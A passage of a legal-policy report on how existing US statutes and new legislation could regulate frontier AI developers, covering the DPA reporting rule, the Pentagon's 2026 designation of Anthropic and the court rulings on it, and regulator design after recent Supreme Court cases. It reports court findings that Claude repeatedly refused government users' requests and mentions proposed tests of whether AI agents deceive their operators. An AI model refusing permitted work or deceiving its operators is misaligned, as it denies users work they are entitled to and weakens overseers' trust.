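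The Supreme Court's tariff ruling doesn't affect these uses much, because none of them is a tax. The more serious obstacle is an exemption for "informational materials" and personal communications. In 2020 two federal courts relied on the exemption when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok. A developer would argue that the exemption also covers a chatbot's answers, and perhaps the weights. The government could reply that Congress was thinking of books and films, not a file that runs a computer program. Neither reading is clearly right, so requiring a license to transfer weights would be legally risky.

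### Conditions on federal contracts and grants

The government can set terms for AI companies that want to sell to it. The Procurement Act lets the president "prescribe policies and directives" to make federal purchasing economical and efficient. A standard clause in federal AI contracts could require developers to follow certain safety practices, admit outside auditors and hold back any advanced model until an expert had approved it. The government could also forbid its contractors to do business with AI companies that refused the same terms.

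Bullock and colleagues expected courts to uphold safety conditions on AI contracts, since judges usually require only a "reasonably close nexus" between the order and efficient purchasing. But in 2022 and 2023, three federal appeals courts ruled against President Biden's vaccine requirement for contractors' employees because they doubted that the Procurement Act authorized it. Courts would probably uphold safety tests on a model that the government is buying, but they might reject a clause that controlled every other model the company released to the public, because it would resemble the vaccine requirement.

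A company can also avoid the conditions by giving up federal business, although a large developer might find that expensive. The president has less freedom to attach conditions to grants, including those that Trump has tried to use against state AI laws, because the Constitution gives Congress control of spending.

So far the government has used its contracts mainly to remove safety restrictions. In January 2026 Hegseth directed that Pentagon AI contracts permit "any lawful use", which led to a dispute with Anthropic, according to Lawfare. A federal appeals court upheld one of the resulting supply-chain designations in September, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The episode confirms that purchasing gives the government considerable power over AI companies, which a president can use to weaken a developer's safety rules as easily as to strengthen them.

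### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can act against one company without a general rule, by bringing a case over "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and asking for changes. It did this with data security, arguing that it was unfair for companies to leave customers' data unprotected. Most of the companies settled, accepting specific security practices and outside audits. In several cases the FTC made companies delete models built with illegally collected data.

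Bullock and colleagues thought the FTC could use the same approach to impose safety practices on AI developers, one settlement at a time. The FTC would have its best case against the imaginary company if the company deceived customers by hiding the virus results and saying that its model had passed every safety test. California's SB 53 may help, since it now requires companies to publish safety frameworks that the FTC can compare with what they do. If the company said nothing about safety, the FTC would have to prove unfairness and would run into the problems over "likely" harm to consumers.

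The FTC can also pursue a company for giving others the means to deceive people. In 2024 it used this theory against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, the agency set the Rytr order aside. A future commission could revive the theory, but it was designed to cover fraud, which is far from a case involving a virus.

A safer option is section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency require companies to answer questions for a study without accusing them of anything. In September 2025 the FTC sent such orders to seven companies about the effects of companion chatbots on children. The agency could also ask frontier developers how they test their models. Unlike section 705 of the DPA, this power has no expiry date, and asking how companies do business is part of the FTC's normal work. Bullock and colleagues thought the FTC was more likely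 to track AI development than to license it.

### Weaker possibilities

Bullock and colleagues also considered statutes that officials were less likely to use, or that would affect frontier models only indirectly.

| Statute or power | Possible use | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Close or seize data centers in a national emergency | It covers radio stations and devices that can serve as navigational aids |
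| Foreign investment review | Block a foreign stake in an AI company | It reaches investments, not models |
| Atomic Energy Act | Require permits for models that could produce secret nuclear weapons data | Free speech, and proof that the developer had "reason to believe" the data would cause harm |
| Copyright law | A court order against training on copyrighted works | It protects authors, not public safety |
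| Antitrust law | Promise not to sue companies that cooperate on safety | Companies must want to cooperate |
| Biological and chemical weapons acts | Sue to stop the release of a model that would help make a weapon | Proof that the developer "knowingly" assisted |
| Federal Select Agent Program | Require safeguards that keep dangerous pathogens from terrorists | The health department reads its power narrowly |

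For the imaginary model, the biological weapons act looks the most relevant because it lets the government ask a court for an order before anyone is hurt. But the company's staff disagree about the virus risk, and knowing that a stranger might misuse a product is different from knowingly helping them do it. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction under a different statute in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), when it held that social media companies had not knowingly assisted a terrorist attack merely by failing to keep the Islamic State off their platforms.

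Copyright has had the largest practical effect of these since 2024, though it didn't stop anyone from training a model. Bullock and colleagues wrote that damages could reach $15 billion ($150,000 for each of 100,000 works) and that a court might briefly halt large training runs. In 2025 a federal judge found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, which a company with its revenue could pay and continue operating.

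### The other map: Labor, housing and banking agencies

Governing for Impact, which develops proposals for federal regulators, and the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, published a very different survey in June 2024, a month before LawAI's memorandum. Apart from the White House, *Taking Further Agency Action on AI* dealt mainly with the agencies responsible for labor, education, housing and finance. It recommended, for example, that the Labor Department use its workplace safety powers against harmful electronic monitoring and automated management, and that financial regulators apply existing lending laws to decisions made with AI.

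The two surveys overlap little because they started from different questions. LawAI asked how the government could control frontier models and looked for any statute that might apply to the companies building them. Governing for Impact and the Center for American Progress started with agencies and asked how AI might harm the workers, students, tenants and borrowers those agencies already protect. Their proposals therefore apply mostly to employers, landlords and banks, whether they use a frontier model or a simple scoring program.

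The sector agencies generally have the stronger legal position. The Labor Department, for example, has regulated employers for decades. If a warehouse's software set a pace that injured workers, the department would be dealing with a familiar kind of injury from a new cause, and a judge applying *Skidmore* would have some reason to respect its view. An agency that used the DPA to ration chips for safety reasons would have little relevant experience and no close precedent. However, a workplace rule would do nothing about the imaginary model's virus risk.

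The change of president also weakened the sector proposals, despite their strong legal authority. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, which means practices that harm one group more than another without any intent to discriminate. Much of the case for regulating AI in lending and housing rests on disparate impact. A later administration could still use the underlying statutes and most of those on LawAI's list. But neither survey identified a statute that clearly lets an agency stop an American company from releasing a dangerous general-purpose model to American customers.

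## Three attempts to regulate frontier AI without a new law

Two administrations have tried to control frontier developers under existing law. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make companies report on their models. In 2026 the Pentagon used two procurement statutes to exclude Anthropic from military work. That same year, the White House asked developers to submit models for review before release, without claiming a power to compel them. Courts have ruled only on the Pentagon's attempt, which aimed to remove Anthropic's safety restrictions.

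### The reporting duty of 2023

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing or planning to develop a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a large general-purpose model that could threaten national security. Until the department wrote a better definition, the order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure that California, New York and Illinois later adopted.

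Companies had to report how they trained these models and protected the training, who held the weights and how they guarded them, and how the models performed in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model do something harmful). They had to keep reporting for as long as they did the work, but they didn't need permission for anything. The imaginary company in the earlier sections would have had to send its virus results to the Commerce Department, and could then have released the model the same day.

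The order cited the DPA without naming a section. In its survey *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, LawAI inferred from the order's wording and later official statements that the order relied mainly on section 705, which grants the power to collect information. By January 29, 2024, the Commerce Department was announcing on social media that companies had to report information, especially their safety test results. When the survey came out that July, the department still had not issued a public rule or notice, so outsiders could not see exactly what it was demanding.

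On September 11, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a reporting rule. According to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, companies would have had to notify BIS every quarter of relevant activities planned for the next six months and then answer its questions. The rule covered training runs above 10^26 operations and computing clusters that could perform at least 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running at full speed, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Because companies would have reported their plans in advance, BIS would have learned about most large training runs before they started. According to Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, the duty would also have applied to companies that only acquired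 or possessed such a model or cluster.

Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbying groups were among the critics who objected that the Defense Production Act (DPA) is about production. Their objection is weak against the reporting duty, because a company that had filed its report could train or release whatever it liked. It makes more sense as a warning about how the government might use the information next.

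A more serious doubt was whether section 705 supports a permanent duty. BIS planned to put the duty in its existing regulations on industrial surveys, which might have helped its case. It published the proposal eleven weeks after *Loper Bright*, so a court would have decided for itself what section 705 allows. The government would have had a fair chance of winning, because the section covers information that the president considers "necessary or appropriate" for carrying out the act, and courts still read flexible words such as "appropriate" as leaving a choice to the executive branch.

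No court decided the question. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and BIS never finalized the rule. The Commerce Department had taken more than ten months after the order to propose the rule, which left too little time to finalize it. A final rule would have been harder to repeal, although Trump's officials could have stopped enforcing it.

LawAI had said the government was "reasonably likely" to use the DPA again to oversee AI, and BIS proposed its rule two months later. The election affected the outcome more than any legal argument did.

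### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The second attempt grew out of a contract negotiation, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That fall the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

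On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the DPA to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The Pentagon was thus threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Agencies with no part in the dispute, including the Treasury and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, stopped using Claude within days. On March 3, Hegseth signed a formal designation, relying on two statutes.

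Both statutes let the Pentagon exclude a supplier of information technology, but only after a written finding that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The statutes differ in how they define the danger.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
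| What the conduct is | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise "subvert[ing]" a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise "manipulat[ing]" a product |
| What the Pentagon can do | Exclude the company from national security systems | Bar contracts and subcontracts with the company |
| Where the company can sue | A federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington |
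| Result in 2026 | Unlawful (August 27) | Lawful (September 25) |

Officials had hardly ever used either law. Lawfare found only one publicly reported use before this, in September 2025.

### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation and the two social media directives on March 26. In August, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

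Lin found that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk. Congress passed the provision because it feared attacks on military networks through a global technology industry. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the risk as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Under *Skidmore*, an agency's early reading of a statute can carry extra weight, and this one weakens the Pentagon's position.

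The evidence was also thin. The Pentagon justified the designation only with a four-page memorandum, which suggested that Anthropic might use hidden access to disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it can't see the military's prompts and can't change or shut down a model once the military has it. The Pentagon also tests each new version before using it. By the summer the government had largely abandoned the claim about hidden access and was arguing instead that it could no longer trust the company. Lin held that the designation was arbitrary and capricious.

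Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity had even less legal support, because section 3252 covers only work on national security systems. The Justice Department did not really defend the ban. Its lawyers told the court that military contractors could keep using Claude for their other work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

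The constitutional ruling was about retaliation. A company claiming that the government punished its speech must show that the Constitution protected the speech, that the punishment would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same anyway. Lin relied on the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and the memorandum said the risk had grown because the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

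The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract terms without speaking publicly. The timing gives this argument some support, because Hegseth set the deadline two days before Amodei's public statement and acted when it expired. But the dispute had been in the news for weeks, and the Pentagon had accepted the same two restrictions for two years while giving Anthropic a top secret facility clearance. The government also told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. If so, accepting the terms wouldn't have removed the supposed risk, which makes it harder to believe that Anthropic's refusal was the real reason for the designation. The morning after Hegseth signed the designation, his negotiator emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

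Lin's ruling didn't require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic, and both sides agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### The appeals court ruling

The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit considered the designation under section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and in April declined to suspend it while the case was pending. The court weighed a "relatively contained" financial loss to "a single private company" against judicial interference with military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had estimated that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026.

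On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Claude had more than once refused requests from government users. The company and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas, which left officials unsure that Claude would work when they needed it.

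Lin had read the same incidents differently. The refusals she discussed involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude instead of the one for national security agencies. Amodei had also confirmed to the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic didn't object to the operation. The D.C. Circuit deferred more to the Pentagon on such facts because they concerned national security.

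The main legal dispute was over motive. Anthropic argued that the 2018 act targets people who tamper with technology for hostile reasons. The majority disagreed, reading "manipulate" as skillfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" as declining to allow something, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On that reading, a company that openly limits what its product will do can be a supply-chain risk even if its reasons are good. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" and deliberate, deceptive subversion.

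The text partly supports each side. "Any person" is broader than "an adversary", and Congress wrote "maliciously" before only one item on the list, which suggests that the others don't require malice. But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that starts with sabotage, and courts often read a general term in light of the specific ones around it. The majority's reading is also too broad. It would let an agency call almost any supplier a risk for enforcing its terms, since nearly every software license limits how a customer can use the product. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, made a similar complaint about the effect on contractors. Henderson's view is probably closer to what Congress intended.

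The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its support of AI regulation. It also found that the Pentagon had given Anthropic prompt notice and a fair chance to object after the exclusion. The act normally requires notice first but allows an agency to delay it when there is an urgent national security need.

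The two rulings are partly compatible, since they apply different statutes and Lin was also reviewing the social media directives. Anthropic could be "any person" under one statute without being "an adversary" under the other. The courts' findings on motive are harder to reconcile. Hegseth made both designations on the same day over the same dispute, but one court found that he was punishing criticism and the other that he was reacting to a contract term.

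The case also complicates the expectation that agencies will struggle to apply older statutes to AI after *Loper Bright*. The majority interpreted "manipulate" for itself, as *Loper Bright* requires, and read it broadly enough for the Pentagon's purposes. But the government was deciding what to let into its own systems, an advantage that a regulator of private AI sales wouldn't have. The ruling gives officials no power to stop the imaginary company from selling its model to the public.

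### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that the Pentagon skipped the notice Congress required and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's.

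Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it was worried about. Courts rarely grant rehearing en banc, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought Anthropic's request would probably succeed because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in mid-November, and the designation remained in force.

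Legal researchers mostly expected Anthropic to win. Before the lawsuits began, Lawfare published a prediction that the designation would fail because it went beyond the statute, lacked the required findings and followed damaging public statements by Hegseth. The prediction was correct in California but has so far been wrong in Washington. Lawfare also published an argument that section 3252 uses "espionage verbs" that don't fit a contract dispute, which was close to Lin's view. In the D.C. Circuit, one outside brief supported the Pentagon and fifteen supported Anthropic, including one filed by Alan Rozenshtein, who co-wrote LawAI's working paper on state bills.

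Supply-chain exclusion was not among the main authorities that LawAI ranked in 2024, although its survey did cover conditions on federal contracts.

### The White House's voluntary review

While government lawyers were defending the designation, officials were seeking Anthropic's help. The company briefed senior officials on its new Mythos model before letting anyone outside the company use it in April 2026, and later gave government partners access. Lin cited this cooperation as evidence that officials didn't really see Anthropic as a saboteur. The White House soon asked other developers for similar cooperation.

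On May 21, President Trump was due to sign an order on reviewing models before release at an event with technology executives, but he canceled. He told reporters that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China, PBS News reported. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and other technology figures, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. On June 2, Trump signed a narrower version without a ceremony.

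The order directed agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may ask the government whether their model qualifies. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, they may give officials access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. These partners get the model before the public does so that they have time to fix weaknesses it finds in their software.

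The order differs more from the Biden requirement that Trump had revoked than PPC Land suggested when it described the two as close in structure. Trump's order is voluntary, and it asks companies to hand over the model itself and delay its release. Biden's required companies to hand over information about their models but didn't ask them to delay a release.

It also covers a narrower danger. If the imaginary company's model could help an amateur make a virus but was mediocre at hacking, it might never become a covered frontier model. Biden's order would have required the company to report, because it based that requirement on computing power.

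The June order gave officials no legal power over developers, and it disclaimed mandatory licensing. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) reported that the order cited "national security considerations that require coordinated action across executive departments". This rationale supports instructions to agencies but doesn't bind companies.

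The same is true if officials privately ask a company to hold a model back for longer than 30 days, because the order gives them no authority to insist. If the release counts as protected speech, officials also can't use threats to force a delay. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), a case about a New York regulator accused of pressing insurers to drop the gun group, the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies to suppress speech. But a company would have to complain first, and one that depends on government contracts or export licenses has good reasons not to.

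The accord that the White House announced with AI companies on September 29 raises a similar problem. The president's announcement doesn't turn the companies' promises into law, so officials would need a contract or a statute to enforce them. The Federal Trade Commission might have a statute it can use. If a company publicly promised to submit its models for testing and then secretly didn't, the commission could call that deceptive, but it could do little about a company that openly withdrew.

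The June order is more open than the private requests that Dean Ball thought agencies might turn to after *Loper Bright*, since anyone can read it and see that it is voluntary. But companies also know what happened to Anthropic. Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that the order, though voluntary in form, sets up a substantial government system for reviewing models. A later president could try to make that review mandatory, but would still need a statute that supports this.

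### Which attempts bound companies

| Attempt | Law behind it | Did it bind companies? | What ended or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty, 2023 | DPA, apparently section 705 | Yes, but only to report | A new president revoked it |
| Anthropic designation under section 3252, 2026 | Procurement law | Yes, for 23 days | A trial court blocked it, then ruled it unlawful |
| Anthropic designation under section 4713, 2026 | Procurement law | Yes | Still in force, with a rehearing request pending |
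| Model review and accord, 2026 | None that compels developers | No | Companies can decline |

The only attempt that imposed any safety requirements on developers in general ended for political reasons, and industry lobbying appears to have weakened the June order before Trump signed it. Within a month, courts stopped Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, the attempt that departed furthest from the statute it relied on.

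These attempts give little reason to think that existing law is enough to regulate frontier AI. The reporting duty rested on a defensible reading of its statute but ended less than 15 months after Biden signed the order. The surviving designation lets the Pentagon refuse a product, but it could mostly do that already by not buying the product. None of the attempts established that an agency can require a developer to test a model or delay its release.

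## How a new AI regulator could be built to survive in court

Congress could give a new AI regulator the powers that existing statutes lack, but the bill would have to say who runs the agency, who can fire them, what they can order, how they collect fines and how much work they can leave to private auditors. The Supreme Court has ruled on most of these points since 2024. A bill that copied the regulatory commissions of the twentieth century would include features that courts no longer accept.

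### What CAISI can do now

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does some of a regulator's work without a regulator's powers. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Congress has not established it by statute, and it relies on NIST's general authority to do research and develop voluntary standards.

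CAISI can therefore publish guidelines, test models already on sale, and sign agreements with companies willing to share unreleased ones. It can't demand a model, require a report, fine a company or delay a release. The commerce secretary could lend CAISI's experts to BIS, which has some power to demand information.

Without a statute, CAISI is also easy to weaken. Collins (2026) reported in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* that CAISI's head, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months. By November CAISI had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

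In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to mandate safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). The administration could require both through its own contracts, but not through CAISI.

### Three places to put a regulator

Congress could create an independent commission, a new office inside the Commerce Department, or a larger CAISI with legal powers.

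| | New commission | Office in Commerce | Enlarged CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would lead it | Several members, usually from both parties | One official under the commerce secretary | A director under the commerce secretary |
| Main advantage | Members can disagree in public | It can work closely with BIS | It already has testers and agreements with companies |
| Main drawback | It would start with no staff | The department also promotes American business | Companies may share less with a body that can punish them |

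The New Lines Institute's *How the U.S. Should Regulate AI After the End of Chevron Deference* recommended a dedicated federal agency with explicit but flexible authority, because neither Congress nor judges know enough about AI to settle the details. That is a good reason to leave the details to experts, but those experts could work in the Commerce Department as easily as in a new agency.

Recent bills have mostly placed AI offices in the Commerce Department. The Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) proposed an AI Safety Review Office there. A June 2026 draft from the House Science Committee would have created a Center for AI Security and Innovation by statute. The GAAIA draft would formally establish CAISI under a director chosen by the commerce secretary, according to the *GAAIA discussion draft section by section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.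 Eleven AI bills cleared House committees that summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

### The proposals of autumn 2026

Senator Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee in January, released a six-point AI safety framework on October 7. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that NIST would set standards for frontier models, with closer oversight of those that show dangerous capabilities or can improve themselves. The government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that companies met the standards. A committee aide suggested that national security officials might test whether models can help with biological weapons, while outside testers might check whether AI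 agents deceive their operators.

Earlier in the year, Cantwell had co-sponsored a bill to write NIST's AI center into law with only voluntary standards, so the framework was a considerable change. The framework has no legislative text and does not settle how the government would enforce the standards, though the aide mentioned civil or criminal penalties. How the standards are enforced matters more for NIST than for most agencies because NIST has little experience policing private companies. Congress could let NIST write the standards and have another part of the Commerce Department enforce them, which would also preserve some of the trust that makes companies willing to share their models.

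Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework could help consumers and industry only if it replaced state laws with a single national one. But if Congress displaces state law, the design of the federal regulator matters even more, because a court could strike down the regulator's powers and leave the ban on state laws in place. Nobody would then regulate the developers. Congress could prevent this by specifying that the ban ends if developers' federal duties end.

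The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write rules, receive incident reports and license private auditors. In November Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, proposed an Office of AI Security that could order companies to correct problems. Officials could make a company add safeguards even while its staff still disagreed about the danger. They would not need to find an imminent risk, as the July bill requires for emergency orders.

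The new power would have to fit with another clause in the July bill. According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would stop a president from using the Defense Production Act for that purpose. Unless Congress rewrote the clause, a company could also argue that the regulator had to use the emergency procedure whenever a danger became imminent.

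### Who can fire the regulator

Congress used to protect members of regulatory commissions by letting the president fire them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court allowed this for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). It overruled that decision 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026, after President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner. The Court held that an agency that carries out a law against private parties exercises executive power, so the president must be able to remove its leaders.

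The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) listed issuing binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing for the government as executive powers. A useful AI regulator would have at least one of them. On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court upheld removal protections for Federal Reserve governors because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which an AI commission created in 2027 would lack. Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) called the Federal Reserve ruling narrow.

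Congress still has ways to limit a president's influence. It can require Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members for any decision, or a vote larger than a simple majority. Suppose a five-member board needs four votes to act and the president's party has three seats. A president who wants to punish a disfavored developer would need at least one vote from the other party. But a president who wants no regulation could stop the board from acting by firing two members and leaving their seats empty. Voting rules are therefore better at protecting companies from a hostile president than at protecting the public when a president opposes regulation.

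The Court also said that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work. Congress could have such an agency study AI companies and publish what it found, whatever the White House thought, but an agency that answers to Congress can't order a company to do anything. The July bill does a little of this by having the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, report every year on whether the private auditors are independent of the AI industry.

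### How much Congress can leave to the regulator

When Congress gives an agency power, it must also supply what courts call an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's choices. The Supreme Court has not struck down a statute for lacking one since 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld, 6–3, a program that makes telecommunications companies pay for phone and internet service in rural areas and elsewhere. Congress had set neither a rate nor a maximum, and had told the Federal Communications Commission to collect what was "sufficient". The Court found this guidance adequate because the statute specified which services the money was for, and "sufficient" ruled out collecting more than those services needed.

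Under that test, Congress can leave an AI regulator a lot of discretion. The standard in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which weighs a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, gives a court more guidance than "sufficient" did. The Under Secretary could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. The bill therefore delegates less power, but it also leaves out smaller models that turn out to be dangerous.

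A law that simply told an agency to make AI "safe" would be riskier. The Court expects Congress to give an agency more guidance when it gives it more power, and Justices Gorsuch, Thomas and Alito, who dissented in 2025, would apply a stricter test. The major questions doctrine already requires Congress to state a regulator's main powers expressly, so adding the purpose and limits of each power would take little extra work.

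### Fines and juries

For decades, agencies could fine companies through their own administrative judges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used this process to impose a $300,000 penalty on George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager it accused of misleading investors. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that Jarkesy had a right to a jury. The Seventh Amendment protects that right in civil cases like those that common-law courts heard in the eighteenth century. The SEC's case qualified because its claim resembled a common-law fraud suit and the penalty was meant to punish.

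*Jarkesy* did not overrule *Atlas Roofing*, a 1977 decision that let the government fine employers without a jury for breaking new workplace safety rules. An AI regulator might rely on *Atlas Roofing* when fining a company that failed to file a report, since the common law had no similar duty. A fine for failing to take reasonable care is more doubtful, because it closely resembles an ordinary negligence claim. The duty of care in the Senate's September draft could therefore be harder to enforce through an agency's own judges than a list of specific tests.

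The safest solution is to have the government sue for fines in federal court, where a jury decides whether the company broke the law and a judge can set the amount. This is slower and more expensive, and the jurors may know nothing about AI. But courts have traditionally not needed a jury to order someone to fix a problem, so the right to a jury trial probably wouldn't stop an agency from ordering the imaginary company to add safeguards. The agency would need a court only if it wanted to punish the company for disobeying.

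### Private auditors

Private auditors can pay market salaries and may keep up with the technology better than officials can, but Congress can't give them the government's power. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and a majority of miners set hours and wages for the rest of the industry. Four years later it upheld a revised coal law under which private producers proposed prices and a federal commission decided whether to approve them.

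The Supreme Court confirmed the distinction in *Consumers' Research*. It allowed a private company to calculate how much the telecommunications fund will need because the commission makes the final decision. Private enforcement of rules has been more contested in the lower courts. In 2023 and 2024, appeals courts disagreed about whether a private horse racing authority could investigate and punish violations. In November 2024, the D.C. Circuit temporarily barred FINRA, a private organization that polices stockbrokers, from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court reasoned that expulsion would put the firm out of business before any government official had looked at the case.

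DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that under the GAAIA draft, auditors would assess large developers twice a year, send reports to CAISI's director and refer violations to prosecutors. This is probably constitutional, because reporting a company doesn't bind it. But an auditor that could keep a model off the market by refusing to certify it would be in much the same position as FINRA.

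### A board and an office under the four rules

Suppose Congress creates a five-member AI board whose members the president can fire only for cause. Congress tells the board to "ensure that frontier AI is safe", lets the board's own judges fine companies, and forbids any release without a private auditor's certificate. An alternative is Trahan's Office of AI Security, assuming the office keeps the July bill's rules on appointments, fines and auditors and gains the power to order corrections.

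| Rule | Five-member board | Office of AI Security |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | The protection against firing is invalid | Little risk, because the office answers to the secretary |
| Delegation | Some risk, because "safe" has no stated limit | Low risk if the bill says what the office can correct |
| Jury trial | High risk for fines over careless conduct | Low risk, because the attorney general sues for fines |
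| Private auditors | High risk, because an auditor can block a release | Low risk if officials make the final decision |

The board would survive if a court struck down its members' protection from being fired, and its rules probably would too. The Supreme Court held in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) that an invalid limit on firing officials doesn't automatically void what they did, so a company would have to show that the limit had harmed it. But the members would lose their independence, which was the main reason for choosing a board. The problems with juries and auditors would do more damage, because companies could use them to resist the board's fines and its control over releases.

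Under Trahan's bill, the commerce secretary would appoint the office's Under Secretary without a Senate vote, which the Constitution allows only for "inferior" officers. A company could argue that someone who writes the rules for an entire industry is too powerful to be one. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court treated members of a health task force as inferior officers because the health secretary could fire them and review their recommendations. The bill should therefore state explicitly that the commerce secretary can overrule the office.

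Under the July bill, anyone applying for an auditor's license must explain how they would prescribe "corrective action" for a developer's failings. If the office simply turned those prescriptions into orders, a company could complain that a private firm was really making the decision. To avoid this, officials would have to review the evidence and give their own reasons.

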